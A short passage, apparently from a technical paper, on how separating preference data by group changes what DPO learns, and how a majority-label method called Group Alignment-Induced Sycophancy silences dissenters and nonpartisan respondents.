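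### Disagreement within groups

Separating the data by group can remove much of the disagreement over each pair of answers. Suppose a town has two groups of equal size, and 80% of one want to close the main street while 80% of the other want to keep it open. Their combined labels split 50–50, so DPO would leave the reference model's odds between the two answers unchanged. If the data are separated, each group's labels split 80–20, and DPO can learn a clear preference for each group.

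*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* removed the remaining disagreement within each group by always treating the group's most common answer as the preferred one, even if fewer than half the group had chosen it. This suits DPO, which can then learn one consistent preference from both replies. But people who disagree with most of their group lose their influence on the model, and respondents who leaned towards neither political party had no political model at all. Keeping every label would not be enough to protect dissenters, because at the usual values of β, DPO would still amplify the majority within each group.
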